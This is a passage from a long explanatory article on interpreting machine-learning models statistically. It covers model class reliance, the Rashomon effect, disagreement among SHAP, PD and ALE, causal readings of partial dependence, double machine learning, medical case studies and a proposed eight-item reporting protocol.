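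Linear regressions on fresh samples of 1,000 cases would give a much narrower range for x1, roughly 2.3 to 3.8 in 95% of samples. That range contains the correct value of 3 and would shrink with more data. The MCR range would stay at 1.0 to 8.1 because it depends on the tolerance, not the sample size, so it is not a confidence interval for the reliance of f0. With 1,000 test cases, the errors of the models x1 and x2 would typically differ by about five standard errors, so x2 could be ruled out even though it is within the tolerance. With 100 cases, they would differ by only about 1.5 standard errors.

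A fixed tolerance is appropriate when the analyst wants to know what another analyst's accurate model might rely on. To learn about the best model in the class, the analyst should reduce the tolerance as the sample grows. Fisher and colleagues prove a bound for this second case, with a tolerance proportional to 1/√n, but they consider intervals from such bounds too wide to be practical and use a bootstrap instead.

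### What the wider range protects against

MCR is most useful when the model class is wrong. Even if no linear model equals f0, some accurate linear model may rely on a feature to the same degree as f0 does. Fisher and colleagues tested this with

f0(x) = x1 + 2x2 − γ(x1² + x2²),

where a larger γ makes the function less linear. They compared bootstrap intervals for MCR with ordinary bootstrap intervals from refitted linear regressions. The ordinary intervals began to lose coverage at γ = 0.3, where the MCR intervals still performed properly. From γ = 0.4 both failed. The MCR intervals were typically two to four times as wide, and larger samples generally made the coverage errors worse.

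They also applied MCR to COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is proprietary, so the researchers used flexible kernel regressions to predict the scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among the near-optimal models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The bootstrap intervals for the two ranges, 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96, overlap slightly. The ranges apply to COMPAS itself only if some near-optimal model relies on the features, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does.

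Finding every near-optimal model is feasible only for some model classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms that list them all for small decision trees. This is generally intractable for neural networks, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses only the near-optimal models that particular training procedures produce. The range of explanations from these models can be too narrow, because near-optimal models that nobody trained might rely on other features.

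The set of near-optimal models also changes with the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) gives an example where the MCR of one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one bootstrap sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, on a scale where 0 means no importance. The feature would seem dispensable in the first sample but essential in the second. The paper therefore recomputes the near-optimal set in each bootstrap sample and reports the distribution of importance across all of them.

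### How much do explanations differ in practice?

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four classifiers to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten features of 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They describe the accuracies as comparable and say that the SHAP rankings agree on the top three features but differ on the other seven. But the rankings can't all agree on the top three, because they also report that body mass index ranks third for boosted trees and last for both the decision tree and logistic regression.

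Their other example, a survey of 500 airline passengers with 22 features, shows larger differences. Boosted trees had an accuracy of 0.91, and the other three models had between 0.84 and 0.86. Type of travel ranked second and seat comfort 16th for the boosted trees, compared with tenth and fourth for logistic regression. But Salih and colleagues appear to have trained each model only once, on 400 passengers, so some of these differences may be due to the sample and would also appear if the same learner were fitted to two different samples.

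In a much larger study, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP values only for test cases that all five models put in the same class. In 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In census data on incomes, the boosted trees relied mostly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mostly on education, sex and age. The relationship feature includes the categories "husband" and "wife", so it contains much of the same information as sex.

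Thackshanaramana concludes that the model class causes the disagreement. In a test with identical training data, the explanations of two boosted models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for a boosted model and a logistic regression. But with its default settings, the boosting software uses all rows and features in every step, so changing the seed probably reproduces the same model. Two neural networks agreed only slightly more (0.552) than models from different classes (0.509 to 0.525). The study also used different SHAP algorithms for trees and for logistic regression, which can give different values even for the same function.

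The models in this study were not quite equally accurate either, with an average accuracy of 0.827 for the best tree-based model and 0.792 for logistic regression. According to a theorem in the paper, the disagreement persists with unlimited data if f0 contains interactions. But in that case the trees could approach f0 and the linear model could not, so the trees would be more accurate.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how much feature rankings vary within and between methods. For 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, they drew 100 random splits into 70% training and 30% test data, and ranked the features by each method on each split. To compare two rankings, they computed the share of features in common among the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten, and averaged the ten shares. A score of 1 means both rankings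 have the same top ten features in the same order.

The same method often gave different rankings on different splits. Logistic ridge regression scored 0.806 for stability on a tumour dataset but 0.224 on a DNA-sequencing dataset. On the DNA-sequencing dataset, permutation importance from a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3. On average, rankings from random forests were the most stable, and those from Shapley values and neural networks were the least stable. Different methods also agreed poorly on the same split, even where their accuracy was similar.

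Gan and colleagues found no general link between accuracy and stability. More accurate methods were not reliably more stable on a given dataset, and no method was significantly more stable on the datasets it predicted better. An analyst therefore can't use a good test score as evidence that the ranking would hold on another split.

The low agreement between methods is harder to interpret because the methods use different importance scores as well as different models. A ridge coefficient and a forest's permutation importance would differ even if both models were perfect. The stability within methods is probably overestimated, since the training sets overlap.

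### Averaging over good models

In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) averaged the PD curves of all the good models instead of choosing one. They used software that trains up to 20 models of different types and kept those with an error within 5% of the best. To get an interval, they repeatedly drew models from this set with replacement and averaged their curves. For each dataset, they then calculated the share of the best model's curve that lay inside the interval. This share was below 70% in 15 of the 29 datasets with more than one good model.

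Cavus and colleagues interpret low coverage as a sign that the best model's explanation is unreliable, but it results largely from how they built the interval. With two models, the interval reaches from one curve to the other, so it always contains the best model's curve, and five of the datasets with two good models have coverage of 96% or more. With 13 models, the interval for the average extends only about half a standard deviation on either side. If the curves are normally distributed, it contains any particular curve only about 40% of the time. This could explain at least part of the negative correlation (−0.53) they found between the share of good models and coverage.

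The intervals also leave out sampling error, because the procedure resamples models, not data. A band for the population curve would need to include both sources of variation, and it would still miss any bias the models share. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) computes PD curves for every near-optimal model and treats their agreement as strong evidence that an effect reflects the phenomenon. That is too optimistic if most of the models are tree ensembles, which all tend to flatten PD curves at the edges of the data.

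The average also depends on how many models of each class it includes. If the software returns nine boosted models and one linear model, the boosted ones determine most of the curve. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) search across several model classes and their settings together for near-optimal models. They found that feature importance can vary substantially between classes, and they question the habit of interpreting data through a single class. Plotting the curves by class would show such differences, which an average hides.

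### Should researchers fit a readable model instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black-box models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and recommends designing models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and recommends always trying to build an equally accurate interpretable model. The Rashomon effect supports this advice, since a large set of good models may well include a simple one. In the heart-disease example, logistic regression was almost as accurate as the random forest.

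These arguments mainly concern decisions about people, where anyone affected should be able to check the reasoning. For inference about a population, readability solves only part of the problem. All four models in the table above are short, readable equations, yet they differ in which feature matters. Readable models also depend on which terms the analyst includes, and they can fit worse, as logistic regression did in Breiman's hepatitis data. Gan and colleagues found that simple models did not always give the most stable rankings.

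A GAM with one smooth curve per feature is a compromise between a linear equation and a black box. The analyst can read each feature's contribution directly from its curve and, because the model is additive, does not need to choose between PD, ALE and marginal SHAP.

The curves also have standard errors. Common software builds each curve from a fixed set of simple functions and penalises curves that bend sharply. For a given penalty, this is a form of ridge regression, and a formula gives the standard error at every point without refitting. As in linear regression, the standard errors increase when features are correlated.

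These standard errors assume that the true regression function is additive, apart from any interactions the analyst has included, that the observations are independent, and that their variance follows the specified pattern. The formula usually treats the penalty as known, although the software chose it using the same data, and it ignores any earlier search for the best set of terms. The usual bands aim for 95% coverage on average along the curve, so coverage can be lower at a sharp peak, which the penalty flattens.

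Additivity can fail without much effect on accuracy. Take the earlier function f0(x) = x1 + x1·x2, with standard normal features, a correlation of 0.9 and noise of variance 1. The best additive approximation is

0.9 + x1 + 0.497(x1² − 1) + 0.497(x2² − 1).

The GAM's mean squared error is 1.02, only 2% above the minimum, because x1·x2 is close to a sum of squares when the features are so similar. At x1 = 2, however, the GAM's curve is at 3.49, while the population PD is 2 and the population ALE is 3.35. With more data, the GAM's confidence band would narrow around 3.49, so researchers who want the population PD would get a precise but wrong answer, even though the model is readable and accurate.

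They could discover the problem by adding the product x1·x2 to the model. Its coefficient would typically be about 4.5 standard errors from zero with 1,000 cases, but only about 1.4 with 100. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and testing them all requires a stricter threshold for each.

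## When can a learned effect be read as a causal effect?

A causal effect is the change in the outcome when somebody sets a feature to a new value, and even knowing the true regression function f0 perfectly is not enough by itself to determine it. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of students whose grades depend on how long they study. A teacher can predict the hours a student studied from the grade, but giving the student a few extra points will not change those hours.

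### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

Judea Pearl's notation do(Xj = x) stands for an intervention that sets feature j to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Pearl showed in 1993 that, under certain conditions, observational data determine the average outcome after such an intervention. If the researcher adjusts for all the other features, the formula is

E[Y | do(Xj = x)] = E[f0(x, X−j)].

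The right-hand side is the population PD. Zhao and Hastie call this match between PD and Pearl's back-door adjustment formula a "curious coincidence". In Pearl's formula, the researcher chooses which variables to adjust for, whereas PD always adjusts for all the other features in the model, whether or not they are suitable.

Whether they are suitable depends on the causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct influence. A back-door path connects the feature to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the feature, as in X ← U → Y, where U influences both. Adjusting for a variable on the path blocks it, unless two arrows of the path meet at that variable, in which case adjusting for it can open the path. A PD curve has a causal reading if four conditions hold:

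1. The other features in the model together block every back-door path.
2. None of them is a consequence of the feature under study.
3. The combinations of feature values that PD averages over occur in the data, so the model does not have to extrapolate.
4. The fitted model is close to f0.

The intervention must also be well defined, and changing one case's feature must not affect another case's outcome. High predictive accuracy is some evidence for the fourth condition but none for the first two, which can only be judged with knowledge of the subject.

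Timing can help with the second condition. Zhao and Hastie analysed 39,797 news articles with 58 features to see whether an emotional headline leads to more shares. Because editors usually choose the headline late, it is unlikely to influence the other features. Articles with extreme headlines had up to 30% more shares, but the PD curve of a random forest showed a difference of at most 10%. That smaller difference is causal only if the 58 features include everything that influences both the headline and the shares.

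### Wrong slopes from a perfect model

**A mediator in the model.** Suppose X is standard normal and

M = 0.5·X + noise, Y = X + 2·M + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 1 directly and by another 2 × 0.5 = 1 through M, so the total effect is 2. But the perfect model is f0(x, m) = x + 2m, and its PD curve for X has slope 1. PD holds M fixed and therefore misses half of the effect.

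Without M, the perfect model is 2x, and the PD slope is 2. That model has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 1 when M is included, so a researcher who selects features for accuracy would keep M and underestimate the total effect.

The PD curve for M has slope 2, which is M's total effect, because the model includes X, the common cause of M and Y. The same model therefore gives the total effect of M but only the direct effect of X. We cannot tell from the data which feature is which, because the three variables could have exactly the same joint distribution if M caused X. The total effect of X would then be 1, the slope of its PD curve.

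**An unmeasured common cause.** Now suppose X has no effect on Y, but a standard normal variable U, which nobody recorded, influences both:

X = U + noise, Y = 2·U + noise.

With noise of variance 1, the best guess at U for a case with X = x is x/2. So f0(x) = x, and the PD slope is 1 although the true effect is 0. Neither more data nor a debiased estimator would correct this, because f0 itself has the wrong slope. Adding U to the model would reduce the slope to 0. Adding a noisy measurement of U, also with noise variance 1, would reduce it only to 0.67.

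Adding a feature can also create a slope where there is no causal effect. Let X and Y be independent standard normal variables, and let C = X + Y + noise, where the noise is independent with variance 1. C is called a collider because both X and Y affect it. The best prediction of Y from X and C is (C − X)/2, so the PD slope for X is −0.5. The slope is negative because, among cases with the same C, a high X tends to go with a low Y. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, find that colliders produce misleading Shapley values even in problems with two features, and they consider purely data-driven importance measures unsuitable for scientific discovery.

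### Separating total from direct effects

The mediator problem can reverse the sign of an effect. In the Boston housing data, Zhao and Hastie found that prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, while the ICE curves of a random forest fall. Since none of the other features is likely to influence a district's location, they interpret the rise as the total effect and the fall as the direct effect. People may pay more to live near the employment centres if crime and other conditions are equal, but those conditions are worse there. Interpreting the fall as the direct effect also requires assuming that nothing unmeasured influences both a mediator, such as crime, and the price. Zhao and Hastie describe all their causal assumptions about these datasets as subjective judgments.

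Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, developed a way to plot both kinds of effect on a model's predictions. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, which does not have to include the outcome. The total dependence plot takes three steps:

1. Set the feature to a chosen value for one case and use the causal model to work out how that case's other features would change.
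2. Enter the changed features into the prediction model.
3. Repeat for every case and a grid of values, and average the predictions at each value.

In the mediator example, a case with X = 1 and M = 0.7 has an M that is 0.2 above the 0.5 that X alone would give. Raising X to 2 therefore raises M to 1.2, and the prediction x + 2m rises from 2.4 to 4.4. If M stays at 0.7, the prediction rises only to 3.4.

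Keeping M at its observed value gives what Loftus and colleagues call the natural direct dependence plot. They prove that its curves are identical to the ICE curves, so its average is the PD curve. This is because holding every consequence of the feature at its observed value leaves only the feature itself changed, as in PD. PD therefore has a causal interpretation for any model, but as an effect on the prediction and not necessarily on the outcome.

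A simulation shows how far the two can differ. Parental income P, between 0 and 1.5, raises school funding F, and graduates' salaries S depend on both:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise.

At a given level of funding, higher parental income lowers the salary, but the PD curve of a random forest rises with income. Extrapolation is a likely reason, since the standard deviation of the noise is only 0.2 and PD combines high incomes with funding levels that rarely occur with them. The total dependence plot uses realistic combinations, and its curve was closer to the true total effect.

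Loftus and colleagues also trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells, using a published causal diagram. As the protein PKA increased, the predicted level of another protein, p44/42, fell overall in the PD, ALE and SHAP plots but rose in the total dependence plot. These results are compatible because only the total dependence plot lets the proteins that PKA influences change with it. But the increase is only as credible as the diagram, and Loftus and colleagues show that a wrong causal model can produce misleading plots. If several diagrams are plausible, they suggest plotting the range of the resulting curves, which is not a confidence band.

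### What "interventional" SHAP intervenes on

Marginal SHAP is often called interventional because Janzing and colleagues derived it with Pearl's do-notation. They distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs that a program receives. Normally the two are equal, but an analyst can overwrite some inputs and leave the object alone. If S is the set of overwritten inputs, the average output is

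E[Ŷ | do(XS = xS)] = E[f̂(xS, X−S)],

which is the value function of marginal SHAP. Janzing and colleagues write Y for the output but specify in a footnote that they mean the output of the system, "not a property of the external world". The equation holds for any model because the inputs fully determine the output, so nothing can confound the two.

In the example with the unmeasured common cause, the model is f(x) = x, and the SHAP value of a case with X = 1 is 1. This value correctly describes the model, because changing the input from its average of 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. But changing the real X would not change Y. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers interventional SHAP suitable for causal reasoning if one can intervene on the features independently. This condition does not justify conclusions about the real outcome, because in this example one could intervene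 on X freely and the SHAP value would still be wrong as an estimate of X's effect on Y.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) applies the Shapley formula to interventions on the real process instead. In the paper's example, marginal SHAP gives zero to a cause that acts only through other features, whereas the causal version includes its effect. The causal version requires a causal diagram, and its values can differ from both the total and the direct effect. In the mediator example, X adds 2x (its total effect) if it is added before M and x (its direct effect) if it is added after M, so its causal Shapley value is the average, 1.5x.

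### Does ALE have a causal reading?

ALE can have a causal reading, but it differs from that of PD. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the height difference of the ALE curve is

E[f(1, X−j) − f(0, X−j) | Xj = 0].

Zhao (2024) points out in *Causal Perspectives*, a talk about Apley's paper, that this is also the formula for a natural direct effect. This effect compares outcomes with the feature at 1 and at 0, while the other features keep the values they would have had with the feature at 0. For a continuous feature, ALE adds up such effects over many small steps. Loftus and colleagues use a similar name for PD because they keep the other features at their observed values.

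If the other features are mediators, this reading requires no confounding between the feature and the mediators, the feature and the outcome, or the mediators and the outcome. When the outcome is the model's output, the last two conditions hold automatically, but the first can fail. When it is the real outcome, all three can fail, and f̂ must also be close to f0.

If the other features are common causes of the feature and the outcome, and the first two back-door conditions hold, the slope of the ALE curve at a given feature value is the average effect of a small change among cases with that value. In the earlier example f0(x) = x1 + x1·x2, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, the ALE slope at x1 = 2 is 2.8 and the PD slope is 1. Raising x1 slightly would raise the outcome at an average rate of 2.8 for cases with x1 = 2, but at an average rate of 1 for the whole population. ALE extrapolates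 less than PD, but it offers no more protection against unmeasured common causes or mediators in the model. In the mediator example, the ALE slope for X is also 1.

### Double machine learning starts from a named treatment

PD and SHAP treat every feature alike, but a dedicated causal analysis starts with one treatment and a chosen set of variables to adjust for. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues compare the two approaches in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the SHAP software documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained boosted trees to predict who would renew a subscription. The discount, advertising spending and number of bugs reported had the largest mean absolute SHAP values, and all three SHAP plots were misleading.

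| Feature | Predicted renewal as the feature increases | True effect | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Falls | Small and positive | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Bugs reported | Rises | None | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Advertising spending | Rises | None | The model uses it in place of its causes |
| State of the economy | Rises | Positive | No difference |

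Customers who need the product report more bugs, get smaller discounts and renew more often, so the first back-door condition fails for discounts and bug reports. The two causes of advertising, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, are both in the model, so f0 does not depend on advertising. The fitted model does depend on it, because regularisation favours one feature that summarises several others, and this violates the fourth condition. The economy is independent of the other features, and its SHAP plot is roughly right.

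Dillon and colleagues then estimated the effect of advertising by double machine learning, a debiased method with three steps:

1. Predict the treatment, here advertising, from the possible confounders, which must not be consequences of the treatment.
2. Predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Regress the residuals of the outcome on the residuals of the treatment.

The slope in the last step, which estimates the average effect, had a p-value of 0.85, so there was no evidence of an effect. On its own, this would be weak evidence that advertising does nothing, because usage and the last upgrade determine advertising almost completely and leave little variation in the residuals. Here, however, the true effect is zero by design.

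Double machine learning depends on the choice of variables just as PD does. In the mediator example, an analyst who adjusts for nothing gets the total effect of X, 2, while one who adjusts for M, mistaking it for a confounder, gets 1. The unmeasured need for the product would also bias its estimate. Its advantage is that the analyst must explicitly choose the variables for one treatment, so others can criticize the choice. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that double machine learning with several confounders gave the correct sign for an effect in real retail data. However, analysts of real data can call a sign correct only if they know it from another source.

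A causal analysis can also answer a different question from SHAP applied to a predictive model. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, analysed an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. SHAP values for a model of unemployment duration ranked having exactly one dependant 13th among the features. When the researchers instead estimated the bonus's effect for each person and applied SHAP to those estimates, the same feature ranked second. The first ranking concerns who stays unemployed longer and the second whose unemployment the bonus changes more, but neither implies that having a dependant causes these differences.

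The second ranking is also uncertain. For one typical participant, the bonus's estimated effect on log unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main analysis. Over five reruns with different random seeds, the estimates averaged −0.155, with a standard deviation of 0.12. When individual effects are this unstable, the ranking of the features that explain them could easily change too. The reported intervals do not include the variation from refitting.

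### Advice to patients

Patients who learn that they have a high predicted risk naturally want to know why and what they can do about it. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that SHAP and similar methods describe patterns in the data and cannot answer these causal questions. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained boosted trees to diagnose kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions. The model was well calibrated and could distinguish patients with and without the disease reasonably well (its area under the ROC curve was 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But its SHAP plot would have been a poor basis for advice:

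- Smoking was the least important feature, although it causes kidney disease in the simulation. It does so by raising blood pressure, and hypertension was already in the model.
- Older patients had lower predicted risks, although age increases the risk. Both age and kidney disease lead to hospital admission, so restricting the data to hospital patients has the same effect as adding a collider to the model.
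- Insulin was the most important feature, although it has no effect on the disease. Diabetes leads to both, and the model did not include it.

A doctor who relied on this plot might play down smoking and discourage insulin, which would probably harm patients with diabetes. Carriero and colleagues add that an implausible sign, like the one for age, does not show that a model predicts badly. The coefficients of an interpretable regression can mislead in the same way as SHAP values. According to the paper, the assumptions needed for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable in a model, such as a treatment. Methods that produce causal explanations for all features need a causal diagram, which is rarely available for clinical prediction models.

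*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of research on a severe gallbladder inflammation, discusses a study in which SHAP ranked low potassium or sodium as an important predictor of the condition. Low potassium or sodium was found in 87.7% of patients with the condition and 48.1% of the others. The review objects to calling this a newly discovered risk factor, because the low values might result from the severity of the illness, its treatment or the timing of the blood test. If the illness lowers potassium and sodium, correcting them would not prevent the illness.

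Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The hospitals' policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The lower risk might be a real effect of asthma under that policy, because having asthma led to the extra care. But a hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would remove the care that kept their risk low.

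## How should researchers report these explanations?

In published studies, readers often cannot tell whether a SHAP plot describes one trained model or supports a finding about the population. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, searched the medical database PubMed for papers from the first week of April 2024 with both "SHAP" and "machine learning" in the title or abstract. They found 38 and could read 33. About 85% of these showed a summary plot, which ranks the features and displays the spread of their SHAP values, and 82% had no plot of how SHAP values change with a feature's value. Among papers that left some features out of the summary plot, only 15% had used a feature-selection method. Most showed the top 10, 15 or 20 without giving a reason. None of the 33 tested its SHAP findings statistically. Only one applied any statistics to its SHAP values, to compress them into fewer variables.

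One week of medical papers is a small sample, but a larger review of business research found related problems. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or of LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one case. Of these papers, 94% used SHAP, 97.8% interpreted the size of the attributions, and 75.4% interpreted their direction. The researchers classified the interpretations in 42.5% of the papers as problematic. That share depends on the judgement of human coders and a language model, whose disagreements the researchers had to settle.

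At one point, the review recommends choosing features with positive mean SHAP values "because they have positive effects on" the outcome. This advice fails because exact SHAP values average to zero for every feature in every model when they are averaged over the same cases that supply values for the missing features. This holds for conditional SHAP because all the v(S) have the same average, and for marginal SHAP because the feature's average contributions to different subsets cancel in pairs. A positive mean therefore shows only that the explained cases differ from the background cases, or that the software used an approximation.

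Three reviews from 2026 show that practice varies between medical fields. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found explanation methods in 61 of 121 studies, including 45 with importance rankings, nine with SHAP and one with partial dependence. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found them in only 16 of 169 studies, and warns that using SHAP does not make an explanation stable or clinically meaningful. In research on sepsis in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* counted 64 studies with explanations, usually a ranking for the whole dataset. Incomplete reporting of uncertainty is not limited to SHAP. *Recommendations for quantitative uncertainty consideration in ecology and evolution* (Simmonds, 2023) reports that studies in those fields often overlook uncertainty about the input data and the model's structure.

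### Two published claims

*Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value* is about second injuries after surgery on the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. The researchers had 30 predictors. They trained a random forest and a logistic regression on the full dataset, computed SHAP values, and labelled the results exploratory. They then drew 500 bootstrap samples, refitted the model on each, and counted how often each predictor ranked in the top three and top five.

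These counts show how consistently the learner ranks a predictor highly. As a baseline, a random ranking would put each of 30 predictors in the top five in 17% of refits. But a high count is weak evidence of an association in the population, because bootstrap samples reproduce chance patterns in the original sample. If an unrelated predictor happens to have a correlation with re-injury two standard errors above zero in the original sample, its correlation in the bootstrap samples will also average about two standard errors above zero. The title's claim is instead about how much psychological factors add to prediction, which has to be tested by comparing models with and without these factors on new patients. Even an improvement in prediction would not show that psychological treatment prevents injuries.

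The second example, *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, is about patients with bleeding deep in the brain. Under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis", the researchers explain a random forest. They read critical thresholds off SHAP plots, draw a diagram of hypothesised causal pathways, and use counterfactual SHAP on borderline patients "to verify potential associations of key features". They caution that SHAP does not infer causality and that their interpretations only generate hypotheses.

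The caution is right, but the heading contradicts it. Changing a patient's inputs shows only how this one fitted forest responds. It cannot verify an association among patients, and the hypothesised diagram is an assumption that SHAP does not test. The thresholds need particular care because a forest's predictions change in steps, which can move when the forest is refitted.

### A reporting protocol

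The following eight items would let a reader work out which kind of statement a study can support.

1. **Question and estimand.** Name the population, the outcome and the exact quantity, for example the difference in population PD between five and seven hours of sleep. PD, ALE and SHAP can give different answers even for a known function, so without an estimand nobody can say what an interval is supposed to contain.

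2. **Tool, version and settings.** For SHAP, these include the marginal or conditional version, the background data and the output scale. A study of tumour grade, *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, gives the software version and the algorithm, and specifies that its values are in log-odds. The scale matters because adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but one of 5% only to 8%. Mistakes with units are easy to make. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* interprets an ALE value of 0.018 as 0.018 percentage points, when on a probability scale it is 1.8.

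3. **Predictive performance on new data.** Report it with an interval and next to a simple baseline, such as a regression. Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, advise researchers to explain only models that perform adequately. The curves of a poor model are little evidence about the population.

4. **Dependence among features and sparse regions.** Report how strongly the feature depends on the others, and mark on the plot where the data lie. In the heart-disease example in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, the PD curve falls between ages 30 and 43, as if the risk declined with age. The chapter gives two likely reasons. Few patients were under 40, and the younger patients in the study had more heart disease than young people in general. A larger sample would help with the first problem but not with the second.

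5. **Data used for the explanation.** State whether the rows come from training or holdout data, and how many there are. The heart-disease curve, for instance, averages over a fifth of 270 patients, or 54 people. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues recommend test data for SHAP, whereas Heiß and colleagues found training data better for the ALE curves of a well-tuned model. Since no single rule fits every tool, the reader has to know what the analyst did.

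6. **Number of refits and what the interval includes.** *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* repeated a SHAP ranking with 20 random seeds. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, all 20 runs agreed on the top seven features, and the paper calls the ranking robust. But the runs differed only in their background cases and in a further 20 rounds of training from a saved network. They did not include the variation that a new sample of employees would bring. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends bootstrap intervals for SHAP values, which can include sampling variation if the analyst refits the model each time, but still leave out the learner's bias.

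7. **Results from other accurate models.** Show the same curve or ranking for at least one accurate model of a different type, because refits of one learner share its bias. The tumour-grade study compares its SHAP ranking with permutation importance, which checks one tool against another. It also reports the coefficients of an elastic net chosen in advance, and those are more useful here because they come from a different model.

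8. **Number of features examined and any correction.** Count the features that did not make it into the plot, and say whether the researchers chose the highlighted ones before or after seeing the results. According to Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues, there is no general cut-off for an "important" feature, so a reader cannot reconstruct this choice from the plot.

### Choosing a hypothesis from a plot and testing it on the same data

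A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-positive rate only if the choice of hypothesis does not depend on chance patterns in the data being tested. Suppose a dataset has 20 independent features, none related to the outcome. The SHAP plot puts the feature with the strongest correlation in this sample at the top, and the researcher tests that correlation in the same sample. The result is significant whenever at least one of the 20 correlations would be significant if tested on its own, which happens in about 64% of samples (1 − 0.95²⁰).

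The same problem arises when a researcher notices a bump in a PD curve or a subgroup with large SHAP values. It is harder to correct here because nobody can count all the patterns that would have attracted attention. Holdout data does not help if the researcher also uses it to draw the plot.

Testing the SHAP values themselves adds another error. The software by Kim and colleagues compares the average absolute SHAP values of features with neighbouring ranks to find significant gaps. By default it then selects between 10 and 20 features, much like the arbitrary numbers their review criticises. It tests the selected features on the same SHAP values, for example by regressing a feature's SHAP values on the feature itself. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP values lie on a straight line, so this regression fits perfectly and the p-value is practically zero, even for a noise feature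 with a coefficient of 0.001. Such tests treat the model as fixed and describe only that model. Kim and colleagues intend the software for early exploration, and researchers should use it only for that.

A split sample solves the selection problem:

1. Before drawing any plots, set aside a random part of the data, keeping all records from one person together.
2. Train and tune the model on the rest, and use only this part for plots.
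3. Write down one hypothesis, including the feature, the range, the direction and the test.
4. Run that test once on the data set aside.

Chance patterns in the first part cannot influence the second, so the false-positive rate returns to 5%, provided the test itself is valid.

Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose one of the 20 features has a real effect that a single planned test on all the data would detect with 80% probability. The same test on half the data would detect it with only 51% probability. The researcher must also use the other half to pick the right feature. If the plot ranks features by the strength of their correlation with the outcome, the right one comes first in about 44% of samples, so both steps succeed in only about 23%. Testing all 20 features on the full dataset, with the threshold lowered to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, would detect the effect in 41% of samples. A correction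 for multiple tests is therefore better when researchers can list their hypotheses in advance, while splitting is more useful when the hypothesis comes from looking at the shapes in the plots.

A new study avoids this trade-off because researchers can use all the old data for exploration. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *reforms*, describe an iterative approach in which researchers develop a hypothesis from existing data and then collect more data to test it. They ask researchers to say which approach they followed. New data from another hospital or region can also show whether a pattern was specific to the original setting. But neither a split nor a new study removes confounding, because an association produced by an unmeasured common cause will usually appear again.

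### One result in four wordings

A hypothetical random forest predicts systolic blood pressure from sleep duration and other features of 4,000 adults. Its PD curve is 6 mmHg higher at five hours of sleep than at seven.

| Strength | Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Our forest's average prediction is 6 mmHg higher when we set everyone's sleep to five hours instead of seven." | The forest and the rows used for averaging |
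| Learner | "Forests trained this way on samples of 4,000 adults predict an average difference of about 6 mmHg (95% interval 3 to 9)." | A random sample, refits, and an interval that allows for their shared data |
| Population association | "At the same values of the other recorded features, adults who sleep five hours have blood pressure 6 mmHg higher, on average, than those who sleep seven." | The evidence for the learner, plus good reason to think its bias is small and enough people with each sleep duration across the range of the other features |
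| Cause | "Sleeping seven hours instead of five would lower these adults' blood pressure by 6 mmHg on average." | A randomised trial, or the evidence for the association plus the causal conditions for PD |

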